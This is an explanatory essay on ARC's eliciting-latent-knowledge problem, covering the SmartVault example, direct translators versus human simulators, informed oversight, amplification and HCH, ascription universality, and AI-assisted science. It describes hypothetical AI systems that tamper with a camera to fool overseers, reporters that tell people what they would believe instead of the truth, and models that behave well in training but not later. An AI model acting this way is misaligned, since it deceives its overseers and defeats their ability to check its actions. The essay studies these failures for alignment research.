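# Improving human understanding as a way to find out what an AI model knows

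## What latent knowledge is and why human understanding limits its recovery

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A model that learns to predict the world may rely on facts that its human overseers do not know. These facts make up its latent knowledge when they shape its predictions without appearing in its outputs. Training the model to report them requires correct answers to reward, but the people who supply those answers are likely to be wrong on these questions. One family of proposals therefore aims to improve people's understanding enough that they can judge the answers themselves, with help from AI assistants, staged arguments between AI systems, or the model's own representation of the world.

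The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded, published the standard statement of the problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper centres on an imaginary security system.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI system does. The core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for action sequences whose predicted video looks good.

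Nothing in this arrangement checks the diamond itself. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of them would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false image. Such a plan gets the same rating as one that stops a thief. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat any set of sensors. They also consider an owner's position unstable if the owner must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

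Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. It correctly predicts that a diamond will appear on screen after the real one is gone, and it could hardly do that without some internal trace of the false image. ARC's researchers don't formally define "knows", but here it means roughly that some feature of the model's computation tracks a fact and the model's accuracy depends on that feature.

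They hope to attach a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough for the owner to reject a plan without learning how the theft works.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net so that they can reason about what a reporter might learn. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables (where the diamond is, what voltage a wire carries, what the camera shows) and whose arrows represent the probabilistic links between them. Given the values of some nodes, one can compute probabilities for all the others. The researchers model the human's understanding as a Bayes net too, but with different nodes. For example, a person may have a single node for the diamond's location, with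 values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space. The researchers accept that real neural networks are far messier, but argue that a training method meant to work in general should not fail on a case this simple.

A *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the human's locations contains it. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the action sequence, runs them through a copy of the human's net and reports what a person would conclude from watching.

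An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. The human thinks that an action leaves the diamond in place with probability 0.9 and that, if the diamond is gone, the camera is fooled with probability 0.05. In the predictor's model, the action removes the diamond with probability 0.95 and, when it does, corrupts the camera's memory with probability 0.98, so that the old image stays on screen. In both models, an intact diamond always shows on camera.

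| | Human's model | Predictor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Camera shows a diamond, if it is gone | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Camera shows a diamond, overall | 0.905 | 0.981 |
| Diamond is there, if the camera shows one | 99.4% | 5.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the bottom row, 0.9/0.905 for the human and 0.05/0.981 for the predictor. Much of the gap comes from how strongly the footage counts as evidence for each of them. For the human, a picture of a diamond is twenty times more likely if the diamond is there than if it is gone, so the picture raises the odds that it is there from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1. For the predictor, the ratio is 1 to 0.98, so the picture barely changes the odds.

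When asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator answers yes with 99.4% confidence, while the direct translator puts the chance at 5.1% and answers no. The difference can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose another plan, also invented, really guards the diamond, succeeds 93% of the time and leaves the camera alone. A planner that goes by the video ranks the bad plan higher, 98.1% to 93%, and the human simulator's answers don't change that ranking. The direct translator's answers reverse it, because the diamond survives the bad plan only 5% of the time.

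Christiano had put the contrast into symbols in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The human's model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a prior P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. Given observations ω, an ideal human answers a question q as follows:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

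The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. If a map c carries its histories over to the human's, the answer one wants is:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer connects the two models through the observations instead of the map c. Suppose the diamond is present in one history, and in another it is gone but a corrupted camera still shows it. The map c distinguishes the two histories, but HumanAnswer maps both to "diamond present" because they produce the same video.

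### Why the training data do not choose between them

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it only questions that people can answer reliably, reward it for matching their answers, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault's machinery so clumsily that people can easily see any tampering.

On such data the two reporters agree. If a robber steals the diamond and the screen shows an empty pedestal, both put the chance that the diamond is still there at zero. If there is no robbery, both put it close to one. The reporters therefore have the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, gets no signal from the data that favors either reporter.

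Adding the hard case to the data makes things worse, because the human mistakenly labels it "yes". Under the usual logarithmic penalty (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a reporter gives to the labelled answer), this label penalises the human simulator by 0.006 and the direct translator by 2.98, about 500 times as much. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which someone rewards a language model for true answers and penalises it for false ones, but gets one label wrong. "Tell the truth" then no longer fits all the examples, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" does.

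Even with clean labels, training could still produce the simulator. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano notes that an AI whose task already requires predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put its own conclusions into words. The map c may also be long and intricate, in which case a training method that favours simple solutions would favour the simulator. Christiano called this last argument "kind of shaky". ARC's researchers then tried penalties on the reporter's complexity and computing time, which might favour translation instead. They found a counterexample to each, but thought some version of the computing-time penalty might still work.

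### Builder, breaker and the limit of human concepts

The reasoning so far follows a routine that Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter ought to emerge there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder must then either show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose a new strategy.

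The next round shows the role of human understanding. The builder now has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers, and training penalizes it for them.

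The breaker replies with a reporter that runs the human's net more thoroughly than any human would and checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes every test the operator can set. But the vault's AI may later find an attack that corrupts memory through transistor physics no human knows, under conditions that look innocuous to people. The reporter will miss that attack because the human's net cannot represent it. More careful or more devious labellers do not help, because they can label correctly only what they have the facts and concepts to understand.

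The breaker doesn't have to show that such a failure is likely, because a single story consistent with what is known about the world defeats the strategy. In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends this worst-case standard partly because it is faster, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He also worries that a method that depends on people being able to outwit their AI systems might stop working soon after those systems pass human ability, with little time to find a replacement. He put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

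Critics find the breaker's models unrealistic because no real network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano replies that messy reasoning will probably contain steps that resemble tidy reasoning, and that he has seen no alignment method that works because of the mess. That is a fair defence of the test cases, but the standard is still very strict, because a strategy that loses the game lacks a guarantee but may still work on every system that anyone builds. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the game, which is easy to mistake for a contest, as a cooperative exercise close to the ordinary method of philosophy.

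*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and that AI help is useful mainly because the records are long. That judgment has to be reassessed for each new generation of models. It also concerns what models do, and a person can follow every step a model takes without having the knowledge behind its predictions.

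A strategy can also fail by being uncompetitive. ARC compares each solution with the *unaligned benchmark*, the model that a developer would train if safety did not matter. A solution is competitive if it takes only a little more computation to train than the benchmark, runs in similar time and predicts about as well. If the safe version is much more expensive or much weaker, somebody will deploy the unaligned one instead. Christiano stresses that it matters greatly whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times, and that only experiments can measure this.

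This condition is hard to meet by improving human understanding. With unlimited time and money, people might well learn whatever the predictor knows. But ARC objects that even if AI assistants speed up science, gradient descent may learn the same things with far less time and money.

### What counts as a failure, and how much people need to be told

Knowledge has no formal definition, so the breaker has to produce indisputable cases. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions: the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. The vault example meets all three if the predictor can also forecast how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room". The diamond is gone, which anyone can understand, and the predictor gets the video right because its computation includes the removal and the corrupted memory. A thief who replaced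 the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would make a poor counterexample, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond had been stolen.

ARC aims only for *narrow elicitation*, which means getting the reporter to give true answers to questions the person asking already understands, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or list everything the predictor knows. Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical one by a method beyond human understanding. The reporter may leave out the method, but it may not claim that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

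ARC's researchers think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety. People already understand the question of whether everyone is safe, and if AI systems keep them alive, well and free to think, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. The weak point is harm with no visible sign. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers tiny machines that bias human brains in ways people would mistake for chance. Christiano tentatively answers that events we don't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand, and that a model planning around those consequences could report them. According to ARC's report, narrow elicitation largely can't catch such subtle manipulation.

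Narrow elicitation simplifies the reporter's task more than the labeller's. "Is the diamond there?" has a one-word answer, but to label the hard case correctly, the labeller must have some way to find out that the camera's memory is corrupt. If the human learned this and replaced their own figures of 0.9 and 0.05 with the predictor's 0.05 and 0.98, the label would change from "yes" to "no". A reporter that still simulated the human's old beliefs would then incur a loss of 5.20 on the case, while the direct translator would incur a loss of 0.05. A reporter that simulated the better-informed human would also give the true answer. If the human's model came to match the predictor's wherever the two differ, the human would correctly label the cases they now get wrong.

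## Amplified overseers and the requirement that they know what the model knows

The idea of correcting labels by improving the labeller is older than ARC's report. Between about 2016 and 2020, Christiano worked on training schemes in which a person, aided by AI systems, supervises a model that may be more capable than any person working alone. He came to think such supervision is safe only if the overseer knows everything the model knows that is relevant to its actions. Much of his theoretical work from those years is about whether any arrangement of people and machines could meet that condition.

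### Informed oversight

In *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B has a utility function U that scores how good each action is, and it gives A a reward B(y) for an action y. If B(y) is an estimate of U(y) that A could not improve with anything it knows, then as far as A can tell, the action with the highest reward is also the best one. But B can be smarter than A and still give an estimate that A could improve with something it knows.

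Plagiarism is the usual example. An overseer rewards a model for original fiction, and the model copies its plot from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better critic and writer than the model, but has not read that book and cannot search every book, and so rewards the copied story as highly as an original one.

Marking down any action that the overseer does not understand is an obvious remedy, but it has two problems. People understand only some of the consequences of any action, so it is unclear which actions this would exclude. It would also exclude actions that reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, which may include much competent behaviour.

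If the overseer knows what the model knows, there is a simple argument for safety. The overseer rewards each action *a* with its own expectation of U(*a*), so a model that picks *a*₁ over *a*₂ for the higher reward picks the action the overseer expects to be better. An observer who would side with the overseer even after hearing everything the model knows must agree with that choice, but the argument fails if the observer would side with the model instead. The argument also assumes that the model keeps choosing whatever the overseer would reward, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves well throughout training but badly when something later triggers it.

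### Amplification and HCH

Amplification is Christiano's proposal for keeping the overseer more capable than the model. A person who can't answer a hard question alone splits it into smaller ones. Copies of the current AI assistant answer these, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, a step known as distillation. The new model becomes the assistant, and the process repeats.

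For a plan in the SmartVault, the person might ask what the first hundred commands do to the door, whether any later command writes to the camera's memory, and what the screen would show if one did. Suppose the person always asks ten questions, and the first assistant only imitates the person working alone. The first combined answer then draws on 11 pieces of work, each small enough for one person to do. The second draws on 111 and the third on 1,111, though the person never does more than one piece at a time.

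With perfect imitation and no limit on the number of rounds, the result would be HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* defined it in January 2016 as a machine that answers each question exactly as a particular person would if that person could consult the machine. The person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on down a tree. A tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of work each would contain about 1.1 billion days of labour, or three million years. In an online discussion, one person guessed that this much labour could get from no calculus to general relativity, but a sceptic objected that nobody in the tree would have time to become fluent in calculus.

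Christiano did not know whether such systems would match the abilities of the machine learning underneath them. He thought they probably could in one variant, max-HCH, where a learning algorithm searches for answers that the assisted person will rate highly. He found the version that predicts what the person would say "much dicier". He also saw a tension between power and safety, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

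### Ascription universality

A large tree could be very clever and still not know which book the model copied. In *Towards formalizing universality*, which appeared by January 2019, Christiano therefore tried to define what would make an overseer informed. A question-answering system A is *ascription universal* if, for every computation C in the relevant class, A's beliefs are at least as good as any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to C. No fixed system could do this for every computation, so A's resources grow with C, and the system is written A[C]. Ideally, A[C] needs only a little more power than C. For instance, Christiano hoped that a max-HCH with a budget of *kn* would be universal with respect to one with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* > 1.

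We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs by interpreting what it does. For example, we can treat a chess program as trying to win and infer that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is a turn's advantage). Or if a program outputs 1 for some number but would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can conclude that it knows the number is prime.

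These methods can disagree. Christiano doubts that there is a single answer even for what a human "really" believes, so instead of choosing a method, he requires A to match the results of every reasonable one. This makes the requirement stricter, but it means he doesn't need a theory of belief. Silly ascriptions do little harm because nobody has reason to trust the beliefs they produce. The one restriction is that an ascription must not itself do the difficult reasoning behind those beliefs. For example, a program that prints "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because it prints "yes" when asked.

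He then needs a way to compare two sets of beliefs. Requiring A to be more accurate on every question would be hopeless, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. The owner who truthfully learns that the screen shows a diamond goes from 90% to 99.4% confidence that it is there, although it has gone. *Towards formalizing universality* replaces accuracy with the trust of some observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those ascribed to the model. E₁ *epistemically dominates* E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

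E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer expects the overseer's estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer could learn about the model's beliefs would be a reason to depart from the overseer's estimate.

The vault example, with invented numbers, shows what this requires. Let X be 1 if a plan leaves the diamond in place and 0 otherwise. The observer thinks that the predictor gives the diamond a 5% chance of surviving under one plan in five and a 99% chance under the rest, and that these probabilities are correct. The diamond's overall chance is therefore 80.2%. An overseer who cannot tell the plans apart says 80.2% every time. With no further information, the two sides are equal and the overseer looks well calibrated. Now let Φ be the fact that the predictor's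 probability for this plan is below 10%. The left side falls to 5% while the right side stays at 80.2%, so this overseer does not dominate the predictor. The overseer would also give both kinds of plan the same reward, so training would not discourage the bad ones. An overseer who had found the corrupted memory would say 5% for those plans, and the two sides would be equal again.

Dominance depends on the observer. The overseer must know every fact the observer knows, including, as one reader of the post pointed out, a random number the observer has just thought up. Christiano accepts that a debate (a contest between two AI systems before a judge) with Alice as judge cannot be universal from his point of view unless Alice knows everything he knows. He suspects that a better definition would remove this dependence. The dependence matters in practice because he would restrict what the people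 in the tree see, since a person given strange enough inputs may behave badly. The restriction also cuts off some of their knowledge, so the tree may be universal only from the point of view of someone who knows less.

Christiano also argues that an observer's trust should be reassuring, since people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect harm, and universality would remove one of those reasons. Under universality, if C designs a computer with a back door that will work, A[C] knows about it. C might still win by luck if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly and that turns out to be true, but nobody could have expected that in advance. This assurance is much weaker than a guarantee that the vault is safe.

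### Reasons to expect an overseer to keep up

The case for universality begins with a program C that searches for a smaller program *f* that fits past data, then uses *f* to answer new questions. This resembles training a neural network. Suppose *f* deduces its answers from a few axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with access to the data can follow the deductions and see how well the axioms explain the data. If the axioms start with odds of one in a million and correctly predict 30 yes-or-no facts that would otherwise be coin flips, the evidence multiplies their odds by 2³⁰, or about a billion. The overseer is then about 99.9% sure of the axioms and can deduce whatever *f* deduces.

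A model that simulates the world is harder for the overseer to understand. If *f* tracks every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, we could reasonably ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to it, but its computation represents only atoms. The overseer has to find a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that connects patterns of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes that this search takes little more effort than the search that found *f*.

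He also works through a case that resembles no human reasoning. Here *f* fills in a square table of numbers A. Each row *i* stands for some uncertain proposition X(*i*), and each entry A(*i*, *j*) stands for the chance that X(*i*) and X(*j*) are both true. The entries must satisfy consistency conditions. For example, if X(*i*) and X(*j*) together imply X(*k*), A(*i*, *j*) cannot exceed A(*i*, *k*). Among the tables that meet these conditions, *f* picks the one with the largest determinant and reads its forecast from one corner. The rows are not labelled with the propositions they stand for. Christiano hopes the right labels would stand out because they explain both why the table obeys the conditions and why the forecasts come true, whereas wrong labels would need a separate explanation for each. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative", and no formal account of Bayesian reasoning covers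 the case.

He is more confident about the case where a program *f* designs another program *g*. An overseer who already knows what *f* knows also knows why *f* expects *g* to work, and can use that to begin understanding *g*.

The tree itself might also go wrong, because with so many people passing messages, some ideas could take over because they spread well, whether or not they are true. Christiano proposed that a somewhat larger HCH read the record of the tree's work, find the best argument that something went wrong and judge it. If the larger tree is universal, it knows about any deception that the smaller one contains. Suppose the smaller tree fails with probability ε and the checker, which has *k* times the budget, fails with probability *k*ε. If three independent checks vote, the probability that two of them fail together is about 3(*k*ε)². If ε is one in a million and *k* is ten,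 that is three in ten billion. The checks may well not be independent, though, because a single misleading input could defeat all three.

### Knowledge that amplification never produces

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a difficulty that remained despite this optimism. Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies some checkable fact also supplies it. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, people can check what Alice says but probably not what she is thinking, even when a model predicts her words by representing her thoughts. Similarly, they can read a bank statement but may not be able to tell how much money they really have.

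*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical society that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. The society trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network accurately predicts the planets' motion many days ahead, but the society still has no theory of that motion. An amplified overseer might well find one, because Newton's laws are short and a tree of people could propose candidate laws and test them against the recorded positions.

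Christiano worries more about knowledge that resembles intuition than about scientific hypotheses, which concern him little because they are usually simple. A programmer who senses that some code will be hard to maintain may have little evidence except that such hunches have been right before. A neural network could hold an enormous number of these hunches, which training kept because they improved its predictions. HCH can reach only the conclusions that people can reach by splitting questions into parts a person can answer, and there may be no series of such parts that leads to the hunch. A large enough tree of people could do the network's arithmetic by hand and get the same predictions, but they would still not know what the intermediate numbers meant.

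They would need a bridging hypothesis, and would then face the problem of the two reporters again, as Christiano had already noticed in 2020. A hypothesis that connects the model's internals to what people would believe can fit the checkable answers just as well as one that connects them to the truth. The argument that the right labels explain more is a reason to prefer the hypothesis that connects to the truth, but nobody has shown that this argument holds for a trained network.

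Christiano compared doing without inaccessible knowledge to running a company entirely on A/B tests, which compare two options on an easily measured metric. Such a company would erode whatever it could not measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own, because a model would eventually hold knowledge "that is never produced by amplification". He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available, and thought no other approach had made progress on this problem either.

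### What became of universality

There seems to be no proof or refutation of the claim that HCH, or any other procedure, is ascription universal. Part of the reason is that no one has defined "reasonable" ascription, so a proof would have nothing exact to establish, and a defender could dismiss any counterexample as an unreasonable ascription. Christiano deliberately gave the notion an awkward name to leave room for a better one, and expected the definition to change. One later attempt at a rewrite replaced "beliefs" with intelligible information that shapes a system's actions, but did not settle which ascriptions count. *Towards formalizing universality* conceded that none of the practical versions, in which the overseer learns alongside a neural network and can inspect it, was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

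ARC's 2021 report in effect set universality aside in favour of narrow elicitation, which concerns only clear cases. This avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a belief, but the problem of inaccessible information remains, because the owner of the vault understands what it means for the diamond to be there but cannot check whether it is.

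## AI-assisted science and the objection that gradient descent learns faster

An owner who knew more about the vault could check more of its plans. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues tried to use this by changing who labels the training cases. They first gave the job to the person who did the tampering, and then let AI assistants teach that person new facts about the world. They found a counterexample to each version. They objected to the AI-assisted version mainly because people might be able to learn what the predictor knows, but only with far more computation than the predictor needed.

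### Labels from the person who did the tampering

In the human-operator strategy, the person who stages the tampering also labels it. The operator can do this without being cleverer than the observers, because the operator starts from a desired effect and needs to find only one way to produce it. An observer starts from the footage and has to guess which of many tricks to look for. Christiano and colleagues give encryption as an extreme case. A person who encrypts a text knows what it says, but an equally able reader might need exponentially long to work it out.

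In the earlier example, an observer who checked three of the hundred software flaws at random would miss the operator's flaw 97 times in 100. Each time they missed it, training would penalise a reporter that imitated the observer.

The breaker answers with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's existing Bayes net. Perfect inference would take too long in general, but the reporter doesn't need it. Suppose the operator exploits flaw 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture. The predictor must then have identified flaw 9, and a reporter that searches the human's net hard enough should find it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the reporter may answer wrongly, but so will the direct translator, which can only pass on what the predictor has worked out. The direct translator therefore does no better on any training case. This argument assumes that the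 reporter has plenty of computing time, which is one reason ARC went on to consider penalties on computing time.

The two reporters differ only on plans that use facts missing from the human's net, such as the transistor attack on the camera's memory. No human operator could have designed that attack, so an operator who carried it out would have found it by luck and would be surprised to hear that the diamond was gone. A reporter that predicts the operator's label therefore reports that the diamond is safe. Such luck is extremely improbable, and ARC's researchers concede that it isn't the most likely explanation of the plan. But nothing in the reporter's training was so improbable, and the most likely explanation may be worse, for instance that someone has killed the operator and a more capable AI now makes the decisions.

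Several operators with different expertise could label more cases correctly, but the breaker can combine everything they know into one net and give that net to the reporter.

### Teaching the operator

The next strategy adds to the human's net. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people change their picture of the world, including reading books, going to school, considering thought experiments and running experiments. They saw no reason to expect people doing this unaided to keep up with fast-learning AI systems, so they proposed that AI assistants automate much of it. A human operator then runs the vault with the best understanding the assistants can give them, and labels what happens.

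The assistants might be misaligned. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling (in which AI systems help people judge the work of the next AI system) are meant to prevent this by training AI only on tasks that people can split into parts small enough to check directly. All three have known problems. In debate, for example, a dishonest side may build an obfuscated argument, one so large that nobody can find the flaw in it. ARC nevertheless assumed the best case, in which the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as they can. Christiano had already spent years on the obstacles to training such assistants, and by then he thought the worst difficulties were those that remained even if the training worked.

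In the vault, the assistants might discover that certain patterns of commands disturb the camera's transistors and corrupt its memory. They teach this to the operator, who designs a plan that removes the diamond and keeps the old image on screen. The operator's estimate now matches the predictor's, at 5.1%, and the operator labels the case "no", so training penalises a reporter that simulates the untaught human. More thorough inference doesn't help that reporter, because the untaught human's net has no node for the fault.

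A lesson that covered only half of this would not have corrected the label. The table uses the same invented numbers to show the human's estimate after each possible lesson.

| What the human has learned | Diamond stays | Camera shows one, if it is gone | Diamond is there, if the camera shows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.90 | 0.05 | 99.4% |
| The memory fault only | 0.90 | 0.98 | 90.2% |
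| What the plan does to the diamond only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51.3% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.98 | 5.1% |

Someone who learns that the camera is unreliable but still trusts the plan will reasonably keep answering "yes". If they instead learn that the plan usually removes the diamond but still trust the camera, they will think the odds are about even. An operator who stages the theft knows both facts, which is why ARC combined the teaching with the operator strategy instead of asking better-informed observers to label the footage.

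The strategy presupposes assistants that can do science, and by late 2026 AI systems could do part of it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars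 of computation to work on them. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but ARC's strategy needs agents that can do the part of research at which these failed and can also explain what they find.

### The counterexample

The objection that ARC calls "gradient descent is more efficient than science" applies even if the assistants are honest and good at research. Gradient descent found the predictor's net, its model of the world, because that net fits the training data well, while people extended their own model by making changes they understood. The two processes may not reach the same knowledge for the same effort, and either might be more efficient for a particular kind of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues suggest, for example, that a more powerful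 successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure-prediction system, might be much easier to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does.

A competitive method may add only a certain fraction to the computation that the unaligned benchmark needs. People and their AI assistants can use only that extra computation to do science. The strategy fails if the predictor uses a fact that people can't come to understand within this limit and that makes undetectable tampering possible.

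Suppose the predictor relies on 100 regularities and gradient descent uses 1 unit of computation on each, so the benchmark takes 100 units. Explaining one regularity to people takes 5 units, and a competitive method may use up to 10% more computation than the benchmark. The extra 10 units are enough to explain 2 regularities, which leaves 98 unexplained. Explaining all 100 would take 500 units and bring the total to 600, six times the benchmark.

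The objection still holds if explaining a regularity takes 1 unit, the same as learning it, rather than five times as much. The 10% overhead would then cover only 10 explanations. To explain everything within that overhead, people would have to explain each regularity with a tenth of the resources it took to learn. The only exception is if the explained model were good enough to replace the predictor, which would allow 1.1 units for each regularity. ARC allows for this possibility, because the assistants might train alongside the predictor, but the explained model would then have to predict as well as the benchmark.

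The bad reporter that survives does its best inference in the best human-understandable net that the budget allows. In the example, that net contains everything people knew at the start plus 2 regularities. The reporter's answers match every label in the training data, because the operator can deliberately stage only the kinds of tampering that they understand. If the vault's AI later uses one of the other 98 regularities to corrupt the camera, the reporter reports that the diamond is safe, and neither the owner nor the assistants have any reason to doubt it.

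Learning two explanations out of a hundred may barely improve the vault's security. If each regularity independently has a 1% chance of allowing tampering that people can't detect without knowing that regularity, the chance that at least one unexplained regularity does so falls only from 63.4% to 62.7% after the two lessons. The planner searches for plans that look good on camera, so it may well find such a method if there is one. People would start with whatever seemed to affect the camera, which could help a great deal more than choosing lessons at random. But they could still miss the transistor attack, which works under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics.

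The problem would also get worse as the predictor grew. ARC would ideally like the overhead to grow more slowly than the resources the benchmark needs. If the predictor came to rely on 10,000 regularities and the overhead grew from 10 units to 100, in proportion to the square root of the benchmark's resources, the budget would cover 20 explanations. The share of regularities explained would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

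Developers could instead force the predictor to use human concepts, so that nothing would need explaining. But ARC expected that a developer who left the predictor unconstrained would get a better one for the same money.

### Whether explanation has to fall behind

The strength of this objection depends on who has the burden of proof. In a footnote, ARC's researchers concede that it is only superficially plausible. A builder could defeat it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar resources, but they don't see how a builder would make that argument. The breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by a certain method, and the builder would then have to find a contradiction in the answers.

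The builder needs something like the universal overseer that Christiano looked for earlier. Explanation could keep up if someone proved that such an overseer exists for models trained by gradient descent and needs only a little more power than they do. An overseer that needed six times the power would be just as universal in principle, but it would leave the owner in the same position as in the invented example.

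ARC would also bet on science over gradient descent for at least one kind of knowledge. If an AI came to think in terms of a deeper physics than ours, people could study how the new entities give rise to the familiar ones, much as physicists learned how atoms make up solid objects. Christiano and colleagues call this an unusually good candidate for science beating gradient descent, but they don't expect the gap between human and AI knowledge to take this form. They worry more about knowledge that has no short explanation.

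So the objection shows that explanation isn't guaranteed to keep pace, not that it will fall behind for any particular model. The protein comparison is only a guess about the resources required. Under ARC's worst-case rules, the missing guarantee is enough to reject the strategy. A developer with an actual vault would also want to know how many units an explanation requires, which can't be determined from the argument.

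### What unlimited computation would change

The objection is about efficiency, which suggests that the strategy might work if efficiency did not matter. In an online discussion of the report, a reader asked whether ARC considered the problem solved in that case. The reader suspected it was still open, because most of their own intuitions about what could go wrong had little to do with efficiency.

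Christiano guessed that helping people improve their understanding "doesn't work anyway", at least not without a lot more work. He expected the failures to be less obvious and the counterexamples to "get weirder", and he doubted that it would still make sense to study the problem separately. Anyone who relies on vastly scaled-up human deliberation to find out what a model knows probably also has to solve the rest of the alignment problem for that deliberation.

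He didn't spell out the weirder counterexamples, but the invented numbers suggest one way unlimited teaching might fall short. With 500 units available, people could learn all 100 regularities and still overlook what happens when several act together. A hundred regularities form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an attack might depend on any of these. Assistants could check many combinations, but the owner would then rely on them to choose and report the ones that matter, which again assumes that their training was safe.

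Another reader asked for any strategy that works but makes the AI much less capable. Christiano suggested training the model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and using science and debate to improve people's predictions. In the vault example, this model would assign the same 90.5% probability as the human to the camera showing a diamond after the bad plan. It would have no information about the memory fault, so it could not withhold any. The planner might still pick a bad plan by accident, but it would no longer choose plans because they exploit a fault that people don't know about.

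The drawback is that the vault's AI can never predict better than people with AI help. Christiano knew of no easy way to keep superhuman ability with extra computation as the only drawback. He thought that such a method would be major progress even if it needed a huge amount of computation, and that anyone who had one was probably most of the way to a solution.

### Training against ever stronger evaluators

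A different proposal in the same discussion tried to make more use of the improvement in the labellers. Training starts with an evaluator, H₁, who is easy to fool. If the reporter learns to say what H₁ would believe, the training process penalises it and switches to a slightly better evaluator, H₂. This continues up to ordinary human level, called H₁₀₀. After repeated penalties for imitating its current evaluator, the reporter might learn never to deceive anyone. The evaluators could also be people who have learned more and more from AI assistants.

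Cotra replied that after a few steps up the ladder, the reporter might instead work out where the training was heading and answer as H₁₀₀ would. This policy would fit every label in the training data, because nobody can supply better labels than H₁₀₀'s, but it would still leave out whatever the predictor knows and H₁₀₀ does not.

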